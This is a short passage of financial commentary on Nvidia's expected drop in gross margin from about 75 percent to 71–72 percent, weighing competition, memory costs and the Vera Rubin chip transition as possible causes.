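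None of this has hurt Nvidia's total sales, but if the company lost pricing power, its gross margin would probably fall before its sales did. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter that ends in January. Competition could explain the drop, but so could more expensive memory or the start of the new Vera Rubin generation of chips.
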